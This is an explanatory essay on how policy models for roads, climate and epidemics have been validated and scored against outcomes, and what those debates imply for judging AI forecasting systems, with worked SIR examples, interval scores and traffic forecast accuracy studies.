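# What disputes over transport, climate and epidemic models teach about validating AI forecasts

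## How policy models and AI forecasts enter public decisions

A policy model is a computer model whose output a public body uses to choose or justify a decision. Transport departments run such models before they widen a highway, regulators have used them to put a price on a tonne of carbon dioxide, and governments consulted them in 2020 before ordering people to stay at home. Engineers, economists, journalists and judges have spent decades criticizing these models, and the people who run them have corrected some of the faults. AI systems now produce forecasts for similar decisions. The older disputes may help in judging those forecasts, but only if AI systems are enough like policy models in what they compute and in how officials use the results.

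### Travel models

The usual tool for planning roads is the four-step travel model. Engineers developed the first versions in the 1950s and 1960s, and Kim, Byrd and Handy (2024), in *Travel Demand Modeling and the Assessment of Environmental Impacts*, find that many of the models in use today still have the same basic structure. The modeller divides a region into zones, enters the population and jobs expected in each, and describes the road network as a set of links, each with a capacity and a speed limit. Four calculations follow:

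1. Trip generation estimates how many trips start and end in each zone, by purpose (work, shopping and so on).
2. Trip distribution pairs the starts with the ends, using the travel times between zones.
3. Mode choice splits each flow of trips between car, bus, train and other means.
4. Route assignment puts the vehicle trips onto particular roads, again using estimated travel times.

Some models calculate the split in step three with a logit equation. Each mode gets a score, called its "utility", that falls as the journey gets slower or more expensive. If the car has utility U and the bus has utility W, the share of people who drive is exp(U) / (exp(U) + exp(W)). With U at −1 and W at −2, 73 percent drive. If a new lane shortens the drive enough to raise U to −0.5, the share rises to 82 percent. Modellers estimate the weights on time and money from travel diaries, in which a sample of households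 record a day's trips. They then use the same weights to forecast travel, often more than 20 years ahead, which assumes that people's tastes will not change.

The model outputs a vehicle count and a speed for every stretch of road, which planners use to calculate congestion and emissions. They compare the results for a "build" case and a "no-build" case. In the United States, the environmental review of a highway expansion depends heavily on that comparison. State transport departments and metropolitan planning organizations, the regional bodies that draw up long-range transport plans, run the models with public money. Their officials are the main readers of the results, though residents and courts also see them when a project is in dispute. Kim and colleagues report that the models typically underestimate induced traffic, the extra driving that happens because new road capacity makes driving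 quicker.

Some agencies have moved to activity-based models, which drop the zones and simulate what each household member does during the day, where, for how long and with whom. The models then derive trips from these activities. They can represent a stop for groceries on the way home, which a basic four-step model treats as two unrelated trips.

### Integrated assessment models

An integrated assessment model (IAM) links the economy, energy use and the climate to compare climate policies. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018) distinguishes simple models that weigh costs against benefits from complex ones that trace how emissions arise.

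The best-known cost-benefit models are DICE, FUND and PAGE, which are small enough to run in a spreadsheet. Analysts use them to calculate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They run the model with and without some extra emissions. Each run turns emissions into warming and warming into economic loss, year by year. The difference between the runs, per tonne, gives the extra loss in each future year, and the social cost is the sum over all years t of

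extra loss in year t / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate, which shrinks losses that lie further off. The choice of r and of the damage function, the equation that turns warming into economic loss, can swing the answer widely. According to the Wikipedia article *Integrated assessment modelling*, a US government body, the Interagency Working Group, used all three models to set a social cost of carbon for regulatory impact analysis, the study of costs and benefits that accompanies a proposed federal rule. A rule that cut emissions could then count every tonne avoided as a benefit at that price. Academic economists built the models, and government analysts ran them and read the results.

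Process-based IAMs are much larger. They link separate modules for the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate, so a rise in energy demand in one module can push up fuel prices in another, which then reduces demand. The results depend mostly on population and economic growth. To find a pathway to a temperature goal, the modeller caps total emissions, and the model searches for the cheapest mix of technologies that stays under the cap. IAMC, the modellers' own consortium, describes such carbon budgets as a common way to represent a temperature limit. Some models solve for all years at once, with "perfect foresight", so their pathways will not include a new coal plant that a later carbon tax would force to close. A "myopic" model solves one period at a time and its pathway may well include that plant, which makes it better suited to studying delay and mistakes. Most process-based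 models leave out the economic damage from warming itself, so they can be used to find the cheapest route to a goal but not to judge whether the goal is worth the cost.

Research institutes run these models, some with direct government backing. The IMAGE model, for example, comes from the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency. The main readers of the results are the scientists who write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the results reach governments through those reports. According to Climate Analytics' *Integrated Assessment Models*, the output helps answer whether the goals of the Paris Agreement are technically and economically feasible. The models' pathways played a central part in the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming.

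### Epidemic models

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the equations behind most epidemic models in 1927. The susceptible-infected-recovered model, or SIR, sorts a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who have it and R who have had it, and moves them along:

dS/dt = −βSI/N, dI/dt = βSI/N − γI, dR/dt = γI

Here β measures how fast an infected person passes the disease on when everyone else is susceptible, and γ measures how fast infected people recover. The ratio β/γ is the number of people one early case infects. If this ratio is 2.5, the number of people infected at any one time grows until 60 percent of the population is no longer susceptible, and then falls. Modellers represent a lockdown as a cut in β, which lets them compare a short, deep cut with a long, shallow one.

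Agent-based simulation replaces the three groups with individual people. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, explained the method in a 2020 post for Communications of the ACM. The people are points in a network, the lines between them are social contacts, and infection crosses a line with some probability. Because infection is partly a matter of chance, two runs produce different epidemics. Wooldridge also points out that the extra realism requires so many assumptions that nobody can explore every combination. The Imperial College model behind the UK's decision to lock down in March 2020 was an agent-based simulation.

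Statistical curve fitting extends the trend and seasonal pattern in past case counts without modelling how the disease spreads. *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025) cites studies of hand, foot and mouth disease in the Chinese provinces of Sichuan and Hubei that used two standard tools of this kind, ARIMA and Prophet. The method can forecast well a few weeks ahead. But it has no transmission rate (β) to lower, so by itself it offers little help to a minister who wants to know what closing schools would achieve.

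University groups run most epidemic models, and health agencies pay for part of the work. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026), for instance, acknowledges funding from the US National Institutes of Health and the forecasting centre of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Much short-term forecasting now goes through Forecast Hubs, platforms that collect predictions from many teams on a fixed schedule and combine them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. Public health agencies increasingly build the hubs into their work, according to *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026).

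It is less clear how far officials follow any of this. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) names Austria as one of the few countries where an ensemble of forecasts informed the timing of COVID-19 measures. It says officials elsewhere more often fell back on rules of thumb.

### Forecasts and projections

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, while a projection is a statement of what would happen under stated conditions. "Hospitals in Ohio will admit 400 COVID-19 patients next week" is a forecast, and anyone can check it in a week or so. "This road will carry 60,000 vehicles a day in 2040 if the state adds a lane and the region grows by a fifth" is a projection. If the state adds the lane but the region doesn't grow, a count of 45,000 vehicles a day in 2040 does not show that the travel model was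 wrong, because one of the projection's conditions wasn't met.

Public decisions mostly need pairs of projections, one with the policy and one without it. The case for the new lane, for example, rests on the difference between projected traffic with the lane and without it. Once the state has built the lane, traffic without it becomes a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under the option not chosen, and can't be measured. Likewise, once a government imposes a lockdown or a carbon tax, nobody can observe the epidemic or the century's climate without it.

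Modellers often insist on the distinction. "The idea is not to present forecasts," Detlef van Vuuren, who works on IMAGE, told Carbon Brief. That fairly describes what an IAM can do, but it does not determine how people will use the output. Kate Dooley and colleagues, also quoted by Carbon Brief, observe that IAM studies have shifted from the effects of a given level of emissions to the measures that would reach a given target, and that this shift has given the models considerable authority over climate policy. A minister who reads that every low-cost pathway includes a certain technology may well treat the finding as advice, whatever the modellers call it.

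### Three kinds of AI forecast

An AI forecast is a prediction made by a machine-learning system or a language model, or by forecasting code that such a system wrote. The term does not cover forecasts about the progress of AI itself, such as when machines will match human researchers. Three kinds of AI forecast have reached public life, and they differ a good deal in how closely they resemble policy models.

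Forecasting code written by an AI system comes closest to informing public decisions. Google's system, introduced in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to write a forecasting program, runs and scores it, then tries variations on the best versions. In the 2025–26 winter season, the developers entered a later version in the US hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common lung infection. They combined many machine-written models into one ensemble and submitted its predictions in real time. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ensemble matched or beat the CDC's own hub ensembles throughout. Bracher and Funk, who are critical of an earlier test of the system, confirm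 that it topped the leader board for all three diseases. Although neither account identifies a decision that a health official based on these forecasts, they went to the same hubs, in the same format, as the forecasts that agencies already use.

The second kind is a probability that a language model produces without a fixed set of equations. The user types a question, and the system searches for evidence, reasons about it in text and returns a number. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from the investment firm Bridgewater. It searches news sources, uses a supervising agent to reconcile several separate forecasts of the same event, and then adjusts the result statistically to offset known biases of language models. Anyone can buy this kind of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a commercial system in mid-2026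 whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost eight dollars and put the probability at 7 percent, with 212 sources listed. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10 percent.

The clearest public use of these systems so far is in open tournaments such as the Metaculus Cup, where AI systems and people forecast the same few dozen questions on topics such as elections and wars. A documented case of a government acting on such a forecast is hard to find. Astral Codex Ten describes official use as something to hope for. In the UK civil service, the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis* lists "prediction engines" that forecast the outcomes of policies as one of three possible futures. Slovakia is somewhat further along. The OECD says its government is exploring AI for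 health forecasting and infrastructure planning, but does not describe any actual use.

Governments have used risk scores for individuals for much longer. A machine-learning system takes one person's records and returns a score or a category, which an official then uses to decide about a benefit, a fraud inquiry or a job. In *The Hidden Governance in AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Abigail Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan discuss a system that rates American teachers by the change in their pupils' test scores. One teacher's rating rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 within a year. They argue mainly that defining "teacher quality" in the code was a policy choice, and that such choices are often made by a vendor and out of public view. The UK's driver licensing agency uses decision trees to help staff judge from a medical questionnaire whether a person is able to drive, according to the government's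 *Algorithmic transparency records*. This system is similar to a risk score but not a pure example, because it sorts cases for a human decision and need not state a probability.

These scores have the least in common with a travel model or an IAM. Each score concerns one person, who can at least in principle appeal, whereas a travel model covers a whole region and no one receives an individual result. But both contain the hidden policy choice that Jacobs and Mulligan describe.

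Machine-learning models that people build to predict totals for a country or region fall outside the three kinds but closely resemble policy models. The World Bank has one that uses more than 90 variables to forecast refugee arrivals four to six months ahead, according to a description on ReliefWeb. It supports a fund that pays for services in the places where refugees arrive. The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) draws on a similar model, which forecasts one to three years ahead and has support from the Danish and Dutch foreign ministries. Like travel models, both have public sponsors and could inform budget decisions.

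AI forecasting systems and policy models differ most in the type of output they produce. The hub ensemble forecasts the next few weeks, and the tournament systems mostly forecast whether events will happen within months. Travel models and IAMs produce projections over decades, under conditions that may never hold. AI systems can produce projections too. Shi and colleagues assigned a language-model agent to each state in a group of US states, let the agents reschedule travel between the states during 2020, and fed the new travel flows into an SIR-type epidemic simulator. In the simulation, infections across the states were 39 percent below the actual total, and deaths were 27 percent below. Later case counts cannot confirm either number, because the rescheduled travel never happened.

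## What it means to validate a model

Modellers check their models in several different ways, and the words for those checks are easy to confuse. Take a program that runs the SIR equations for a city with a new disease:

- Verification means checking that the code does what its authors intended. Early in an epidemic the equations have a simple exact solution, in which infections grow at the constant rate β − γ, so a programmer can check that the program reproduces it.
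- Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until it fits known data. Here the modeller raises or lowers β until the simulated cases match the reported ones. (Forecasters also call a set of probabilities "calibrated" if events given 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time, which is a different matter.)
- Confirmation is agreement between a model's predictions and later observations. If the program gets the next fortnight's cases about right, that confirms it to some degree.
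- Validation means testing whether the model is good enough for a stated use, such as deciding how many hospital beds to keep free next week.

A program can pass one check and fail another. Code without bugs may still leave out something important about the disease, and code with a bug can fit the data well if the modeller has tuned β to offset the bug.

Some people use these words differently. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some ecologists called validation essential while others called it impossible. They disagreed partly about what the word means and partly about what we can conclude about a model from a good fit.

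### Why a good fit does not prove a model

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) makes the best-known case that it is impossible to verify a model of a natural system. The paper uses "verify" in its older sense, to establish that something is true.

The argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a proof in arithmetic, nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. Everyday statements are open because they don't cover everything that might happen. Someone may sincerely promise to stay home and work if it rains, then go out in the rain because their mother has died. Models of nature are open too. A groundwater modeller needs a value for how easily water passes through every block of rock. The blocks may be kilometres across, but the measurements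 come from much smaller samples and rest on further assumptions.

When such a model's prediction fails, the modeller often cannot tell which assumption is wrong. A successful prediction does not prove the model correct either, because several different models can produce the same output, and two errors within one model can cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues say that modellers who treat a match with data as proof are affirming the consequent, a logical fallacy. For example, if rain keeps a person at home, finding the person at home does not show that it is raining.

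*What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) describes a 1963 forecast by the research institute Resources for the Future that was about right for American energy use in 1980 because its errors cancelled. Energy use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s, and then the oil embargoes of the 1970s, which the forecasters had not anticipated, slowed its growth. The forecast would have impressed anyone who checked it in 1980, but its medium projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules, and the country used 103.

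To check a model, modellers often calibrate it on half of the data and test it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually does poorly on the test, so the modellers adjust its parameters again, and the second half of the data becomes part of the calibration. Even a model that passes has been tested only under past conditions. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models whose predictions researchers later compared with what happened. None of the five had predicted accurately.

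Oreskes and her co-authors conclude that observations can only partly confirm a model, and that more numerous and more varied successes give it more support. They prefer to describe a model's fit as "good" or "poor" rather than call the model valid. The National Academies' *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) accepted this argument and preferred the word "evaluation", as Oreskes had in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models* (1998).

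The logic is sound, but it applies to every scientific hypothesis, as the paper itself acknowledges, so a minister can't use it to decide which models to distrust. The point about rival models is more useful in practice, because one can ask whether the rivals would lead to different decisions.

### Two models that fit the same data

The SIR equations give a simple example. At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation for infected people becomes dI/dt = (β − γ)I. Infections therefore grow at the rate r = β − γ. If people stay infectious for T days on average, then γ = 1/T, and the number of people whom one early case infects is

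R = β/γ = (r + γ)/γ = 1 + rT

Suppose reported cases are growing at r = 0.2 a day, so they double every three and a half days. One team of modellers assumes people are infectious for five days, and another assumes ten. To stop growth, a government must cut contacts by a share c such that R(1 − c) = 1, which gives c = 1 − 1/R.

| | Five-day model | Ten-day model |
|---|---|---|
| γ (recovery rate per day) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
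| β (transmission rate per day) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Growth rate r before any measures | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R | 2 | 3 |
| Cut in contacts that stops growth | 50% | 67% |
| Growth rate after a 60% cut | −0.04 | +0.02 |

The two models fit the early case counts equally well and give the same forecast for next week if nothing changes. But if government measures cut contacts by 60 percent, infections would halve about every 17 days in the five-day model and double about every 35 days in the ten-day model.

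A study that traced patients' contacts and measured how long they remained infectious could settle the matter, whereas more case counts from the same early period would not. Data from the weeks after the measures began could also settle it, but by then the government would have made its choice. Both models may be good enough to predict next week's cases, but at least one of them is not good enough to determine whether a 60 percent cut will do.

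### Fitness for a stated use

This is roughly how defenders of validation answer Oreskes and colleagues. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) borrows a definition from the systems analysts Hugh Miser and Edward Quade, on which a valid model is a representation adequate for the study's purposes. Hodges, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thought that people who despaired of validation had forgotten the part about purpose. *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003), also from RAND, allows qualified verdicts, so an analyst might call a model valid for exploring possibilities without calling it valid for prediction.

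Oreskes and colleagues also objected to this, asking who decides what is adequate. They discuss a team that worked on the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The team wanted its models to be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, which left open whether the regulations were adequate. The concern is justified, because an agency can always choose a purpose that its model is sure to serve. But this seems to be a reason for the agency to state publicly its purpose and the size of error it will accept before anyone runs the test, so that outsiders can dispute both.

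The two camps also disagree about which conditions to test a model under. The Yucca Mountain team argued that tests under conditions irrelevant to the regulations waste money and may lead people to reject a serviceable model. Oreskes and colleagues reply that success in varied conditions supports the ideas behind a model, while failures show its limits. Which side is right probably depends on the model's use. A weekly case forecast can be tested repeatedly on the task it is meant for, but a model used to advise on an untried measure can't, so success under varied conditions may be the closest it will come to such a test.

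### When prediction can be tested, and what to do when it can't

Hodges and Dewar, in *Is it you or your model talking*, a RAND report of 1992, set out when a model can earn high confidence as a predictor. As Craig and colleagues summarize them, there are four conditions on the situation being modelled:

1. People can observe it.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. Its structure also stays constant when conditions that the model does not specify vary.
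4. It allows people to collect ample and accurate data.

Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, and engineers predict them precisely enough to run GPS. Long-range energy forecasts fail the two conditions about constancy, because people invent things and change their habits. Forecasts of hospital admissions a week ahead come fairly close to meeting all four, at least while behaviour changes slowly. Forecasts of a first lockdown's effect do not, because a lockdown is meant to change how people behave.

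A model that fails the conditions may still be useful. Hodges calls a model "bad" if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible or if it is simply conjecture. He finds six legitimate uses for bad models, each of which requires its own kind of check.

| Use | Example from Hodges | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | An Air Force program that shows where broken and working parts are | Whether it summarizes the data correctly |
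| Running an automatic system | Statistical filters that control traffic on freeway on-ramps | Whether the whole system works well |
| Arguing from an extreme case | A combat simulation that is kinder to new weapons than a real battle | Whether reality really is harsher |
| Prompting ideas | A spreadsheet that suggests how to move supplies in wartime | Whether the ideas hold up on other evidence |
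| Selling an idea | An architect's scale model | Whether it shows the idea fairly, with suitable warnings |
| Training | A train simulator with zebra stripes outside the side windows, which distract trainees less than realistic scenery | Whether trainees learn the intended behaviour |

Arguing from an extreme case could help the government with its two epidemic models. If doctors are sure that nobody stays infectious for more than ten days, the ten-day model is the worst case, and a 70 percent cut in contacts stops growth in either model, so the government need not know which is right. Steven Bankes, another RAND researcher, described this kind of work in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), in which analysts run a model under many assumptions and see which conclusions still hold.

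The argument works only if the case really is extreme. Both epidemic models assume that people can infect others as soon as they catch the disease. If there is instead an average delay of three days, the same growth rate implies a higher R. In the ten-day model, the delay multiplies R by 1 + 0.2 × 3, raising it to 4.8, and stopping growth now takes a cut of 79 percent. The supposed worst case was too mild because both models left out this delay.

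Hodges is most critical of the claim that bad models provide insight. A bad model can draw attention to something, he says, but the truth "must be found elsewhere". He jokes that analysts could get the same benefit more cheaply than from a combat model by printing briefing charts with blanks for the numbers, paying a 15-year-old nephew to fill them in, and throwing away every set for which nobody can think of a plausible explanation. The comparison is unfair to models with well-tested parts, but it applies to any model whose users check only whether the output looks reasonable.

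### Testing models of the far future

Process-based IAMs have the same problem as long-range energy forecasts, but worse, since many of them run to the end of the century. *Evaluating integrated assessment models of global climate change* (Schwanitz, 2013) examined how to test them, given how widely their results inform policy. *Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation* (Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues, 2021) later synthesised the research and reviewed six evaluation methods, including historical simulations, stylised facts and model diagnostics.

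In a historical simulation, modellers start the model in a past year, say 1970, feed in actual population and economic growth, and compare the simulated energy system with the real one. This can reveal that a model has countries switching fuels much faster than they ever have, but it can't show how an economy would respond to a carbon price higher than any government has charged. A good fit is also less impressive because the modellers already know how the history turned out.

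Stylised facts are broad regularities, such as the shrinking share of farming in an economy as a country gets richer. Checking a model's pathways against them is an easy way to catch strange behaviour, but regularities can end. For several decades before the oil embargo of 1973, American energy use rose in step with economic output. According to Craig and colleagues, the last official forecast before the embargo assumed continued growth and put energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules, nearly twice the actual figure. A model that broke the pattern in 1972 would have looked wrong but been more accurate. Climate policy is meant to break such patterns, so a departure from a stylised fact needs explaining but doesn't by itself count against a model.

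In diagnostic tests, modellers apply the same change, such as a rise in the carbon price, to several models and record how far and how fast emissions fall in each. The results can show that one model estimates a low cost for climate policy because its energy system responds easily, but they don't show which model's response is realistic. Agreement between models doesn't prove they are right either, because they can share an error, like the missing delay in the two epidemic models. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes, can identify the assumptions that matter most, but modellers need other evidence to find the right values for them.

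Wilson and colleagues find that every method has strengths and constraints, and they propose using several together to establish a model's appropriateness, interpretability, credibility and relevance. They do not include predictive accuracy among these criteria. A process-based IAM that leaves out climate damage is not appropriate for weighing a temperature goal against its cost. Its results are easier to interpret if a reader can find out why, for instance, a pathway contains so many nuclear plants. The criteria fit how governments use these models, but they leave a lot to judgment, and a minister can be wrong to find a model credible. Some of the researchers who proposed the criteria, including Detlef van Vuuren of the IMAGE team, also build IAMs, so they are partly setting the standards for their own work.

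### A benchmark score and a policy question

Suppose a language model scores very well on a benchmark of several hundred forecasting questions, such as who will win an election or how many people will be hospitalized with flu next week. A health ministry wants to ask it whether closing schools for six weeks would keep hospitals from overflowing.

The score confirms the model's ability on questions like those in the benchmark. If events it gave a 70 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time, its probabilities were also calibrated on those questions. Neither result validates the model for decisions about schools. The benchmark tested forecasts, but the ministry needs two projections, one with the closure and one without. Two language models could have the same score and still give different projections for school closures, just as the five-day and ten-day models give the same forecast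 for next week but different projections for a 60 percent cut.

Verification doesn't help much with a language model. Engineers can check the code that searches for news and averages the answers, but the model's parameters come from training, so there is no intended calculation to check them against. The epidemic models are easier to question because a critic can ask for the clinical evidence behind the five-day infectious period. A language model can produce a sensible explanation of its forecast, but that explanation may not describe how the system arrived at its number. In this respect it is also harder to assess than the groundwater models that Oreskes and colleagues had in mind in 1994, when they remarked that their argument no doubt held for many artificial intelligence models too.

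A supporter of the language model could fairly reply that, on Oreskes and colleagues' view, varied successes count for something. A system that does well on elections, prices and epidemics has more evidence in its favour than one that has only forecast flu, which is a good reason to prefer a high-scoring language model to a low-scoring one. But the variety needs to include questions about what a policy changes. The ministry could collect past school closures, ideally from places where some districts closed schools and similar ones kept them open, and leave out any whose results the model might have seen in training. It could then set the largest error it would accept and ask the model to estimate the difference each closure made. There may be few suitable cases, and the results would be rough, but they would be relevant to the ministry's intended use.

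If the ministry can't run such a test, it can still fall back on the uses that Hodges allows. Craig and colleagues class neural networks, the technology behind language models, with the filters that control freeway on-ramps, which have to work but don't have to represent traffic accurately. That standard is reasonable for weekly forecasts of hospital admissions, where mistakes show up within days. It doesn't suit a school closure, which a ministry may order once and can never compare with the alternative. The language model can still prompt ideas about the closure, such as the possibility that some nurses will have to stay at home with their children, leaving hospitals short of staff just as patients arrive. The ministry can check that against staff records, and if the worry proves justified, the records are the evidence for acting on it.

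## Scoring forecasts against what happened

A ministry that relies on weekly forecasts of hospital admissions needs a way to say how wrong they have been. Transport researchers mostly use the percent difference from forecast:

(actual count − forecast) / forecast × 100

If planners forecast 20,000 vehicles a day on a new road and 15,000 use it, traffic is 25 percent below the forecast. Dividing the difference by the actual count instead makes the same forecast 33 percent too high, so it helps to check which divisor each study uses before comparing them.

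Bias is the average of these differences over many roads, with the plus and minus signs kept. Spread is how far the differences scatter around that average. Researchers often describe it by the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose nine forecasts in ten. The mean absolute error is the average with the minus signs dropped, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

Suppose traffic is 20 percent below forecast on half of one agency's roads and 20 percent above forecast on the rest, while it is 20 percent below forecast on all of a second agency's roads. Both agencies have a mean absolute error of 20 percent. But the second is much better off, because it can cut its next forecast by a fifth and expect to be about right, while the first has no bias to remove. In *Travel Demand Forecasts*, a set of slides on toll roads, Bain (2016) therefore advises analysts to adjust for bias before measuring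 random error.

### Scoring a range

Forecasters often give a range as well as a single number. An obvious check is coverage: 80 percent intervals should contain the outcome 80 percent of the time. But a forecaster could pass by giving an absurdly wide interval four times out of five and a hopeless one the fifth time. The interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain for epidemiologists, charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

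(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. For an 80 percent interval, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 2/0.2 = 10 points. If a forecaster gives 100 to 200 admissions and the outcome is 230, the score is 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. A rival who gave 80 to 260 scores only the interval's width, 180, because the outcome falls inside it.

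| Outcome | Score for 100 to 200 | Score for 80 to 260 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 180 |
| 205 | 150 | 180 |
| 230 | 400 | 180 |
| 300 | 1,100 | 580 |

The penalty of 2/α gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Raising the top of the interval by one admission worsens the score by one point whatever happens, but improves it by ten points if the outcome lies higher still. The forecaster therefore does best to raise the top until they see only a 10 percent chance of a higher outcome. The same reasoning applies to the bottom end, which leaves 80 percent in between. Statisticians call a score that rewards honesty in this way "proper".

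The weighted interval score combines the scores of several prediction intervals with the absolute error of the median forecast. It multiplies each interval's score by α/2, where α is the probability the forecast places outside that interval, so each unit of a miss adds the same penalty for every interval. The result is in the units of the data, and it equals the absolute error when a forecaster gives only one number.

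Two proper scores can still rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one centred on about 60 cases and the other on about 80, when the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It ranks the lower forecast first, because that forecast was vaguer and so gave 190 slightly more probability. The weighted interval score ranks the higher forecast first, because its numbers were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the pessimistic end of each forecast would have had 118 beds under the lower one and 128 under the higher, so it would probably prefer the higher forecast too.

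### Roads

The largest collection of road forecasts covers 1,291 projects in six American states and four European countries. Jawad Hoque, Gregory Erhardt and colleagues compiled it for a research programme of the US National Academies. *Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts* (Hoque 2022) reports that traffic was on average 5.6 percent lower than forecast, with a mean absolute difference of 17.3 percent. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the difference were −37.6 and +36.9 percent, so a planner with a forecast of 20,000 vehicles a day should have been ready for between about 12,500 and 27,400.

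The 2008 recession accounts for the bias. Many of the roads opened during or soon after it, and according to the National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research*, each extra percentage point of unemployment in the opening year was associated with about 3 percent less traffic. When the researchers adjusted the counts for unemployment, the average difference moved from −5.6 to +1.3 percent, but the spread did not shrink. A better economic forecast would have reduced the bias but left most of the errors on individual roads.

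These errors would seldom have changed a road's design. For about 95 percent of the road segments, the actual traffic needed the same number of lanes as the forecast traffic. But a correct lane count can't show that a road was worth building, because nobody observes what traffic would have been without it.

The sample has serious gaps and, as the National Academies report acknowledges, is not a random sample of road forecasts. Agencies rarely archived their forecasts, and the ones they kept tended to be for big projects. One agency that had recorded nearly every forecast since the early 2000s supplied 44 percent of the sample, much of it routine work such as resurfacing. The researchers had to assume an opening date for 488 projects, and they don't know what methods the forecasters used for about half of the projects.

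In an earlier study of 183 roads, nine in ten of them toll-free, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that half the forecasts missed by at least 20 percent and that accuracy had not improved in 30 years. The newer data show improvement, but recent years contain more small projects, which are easier to forecast. That makes it harder to tell whether forecasting itself has improved.

### Toll roads and public transport

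Toll-road forecasts have done worse. Between 2002 and 2005, Robert Bain and colleagues at the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's collected forecasts for 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world. BITRE (2019), a review by the Australian government's transport research bureau, summarizes their results. First-year traffic averaged 77 percent of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. The average never rose above 80 percent in the first five years, so the shortfall wasn't just due to drivers taking time to discover the road. The true record is probably worse, because projects with good credit were over-represented in the sample.

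By contrast, Bain's later study of 55 toll-free British roads found that errors fell evenly on both sides of the mean and that nine in ten traffic counts came within 27.5 percent of the forecast, according to slides from the same Australian symposium, also published by BITRE (2019).

Forecasts for railways and other public transport look more like those for toll roads. Hoque found that 164 large public transport projects carried, on average, 24.6 percent fewer passengers than forecast. Some of that shortfall has an innocent explanation. Bus ridership in American cities fell by almost 15 percent between 2012 and 2018, even though the economy and population were growing. Hoque attributes much of the fall to ride-hailing, cheaper fuel and higher fares. Adjusting for these changes made the forecasts look more accurate.

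### Why the forecasts run high

Forecasters may simply have got the inputs or the model wrong. Traffic was below forecast on all six projects that the National Academies team re-examined in detail. On a bypass at Cynthiana, Kentucky, the main mistake was overestimating traffic from outside the area, and correcting it brought the forecasts for three of the four segments within 4 percent of the count. On a bridge in Palm City, Florida, traffic was 60 percent below forecast, and correcting the inputs only reduced the gap to 56 percent, so most of it remains unexplained.

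The consultancy Frontier Economics (2014) suggests that existing toll-road models may not capture the effect of price. Sydney's Cross City Tunnel opened in 2005 with about a third of the forecast traffic. When the operator dropped the toll for five weeks, traffic jumped at once.

Demand forecasts may also be too high because of optimism bias, where people who work on a project sincerely expect too much of it. Or promoters may inflate demand to win funding, which Flyvbjerg calls "strategic misrepresentation".

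In 2013 the economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau suggested that forecasts for completed projects can also be too high without optimism or dishonesty. Suppose ten proposed roads would each carry 10,000 vehicles a day, and forecasters, by chance, predict 8,000 for half of them and 12,000 for the other half. The ten forecasts are unbiased on average, but the government builds only the five roads with the higher forecasts, and each carries 17 percent less traffic than predicted.

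In Flyvbjerg's study, traffic on toll-free roads was on average 9.5 percent above forecast. If forecasters were optimistic about traffic in general, it should have fallen short there too. American states receive much of their road money by formula, so a high forecast has less influence on whether they build a toll-free road. This evidence fits misrepresentation and selection better than general optimism, but it isn't decisive, because a low traffic forecast can also strengthen the case for a toll-free road by making it look less congested.

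Bain's team found that overestimates were more common in countries with no history of tolls. Promoters there presumably want funding as much as promoters elsewhere, so the difference suggests that forecasters honestly didn't know how drivers would respond to a toll. The selection of projects with high forecasts can't fully explain overestimates either. Agencies resurface worn-out roads whether the traffic forecast is high or low, yet traffic on resurfaced roads also fell short of forecast, probably because of the recession.

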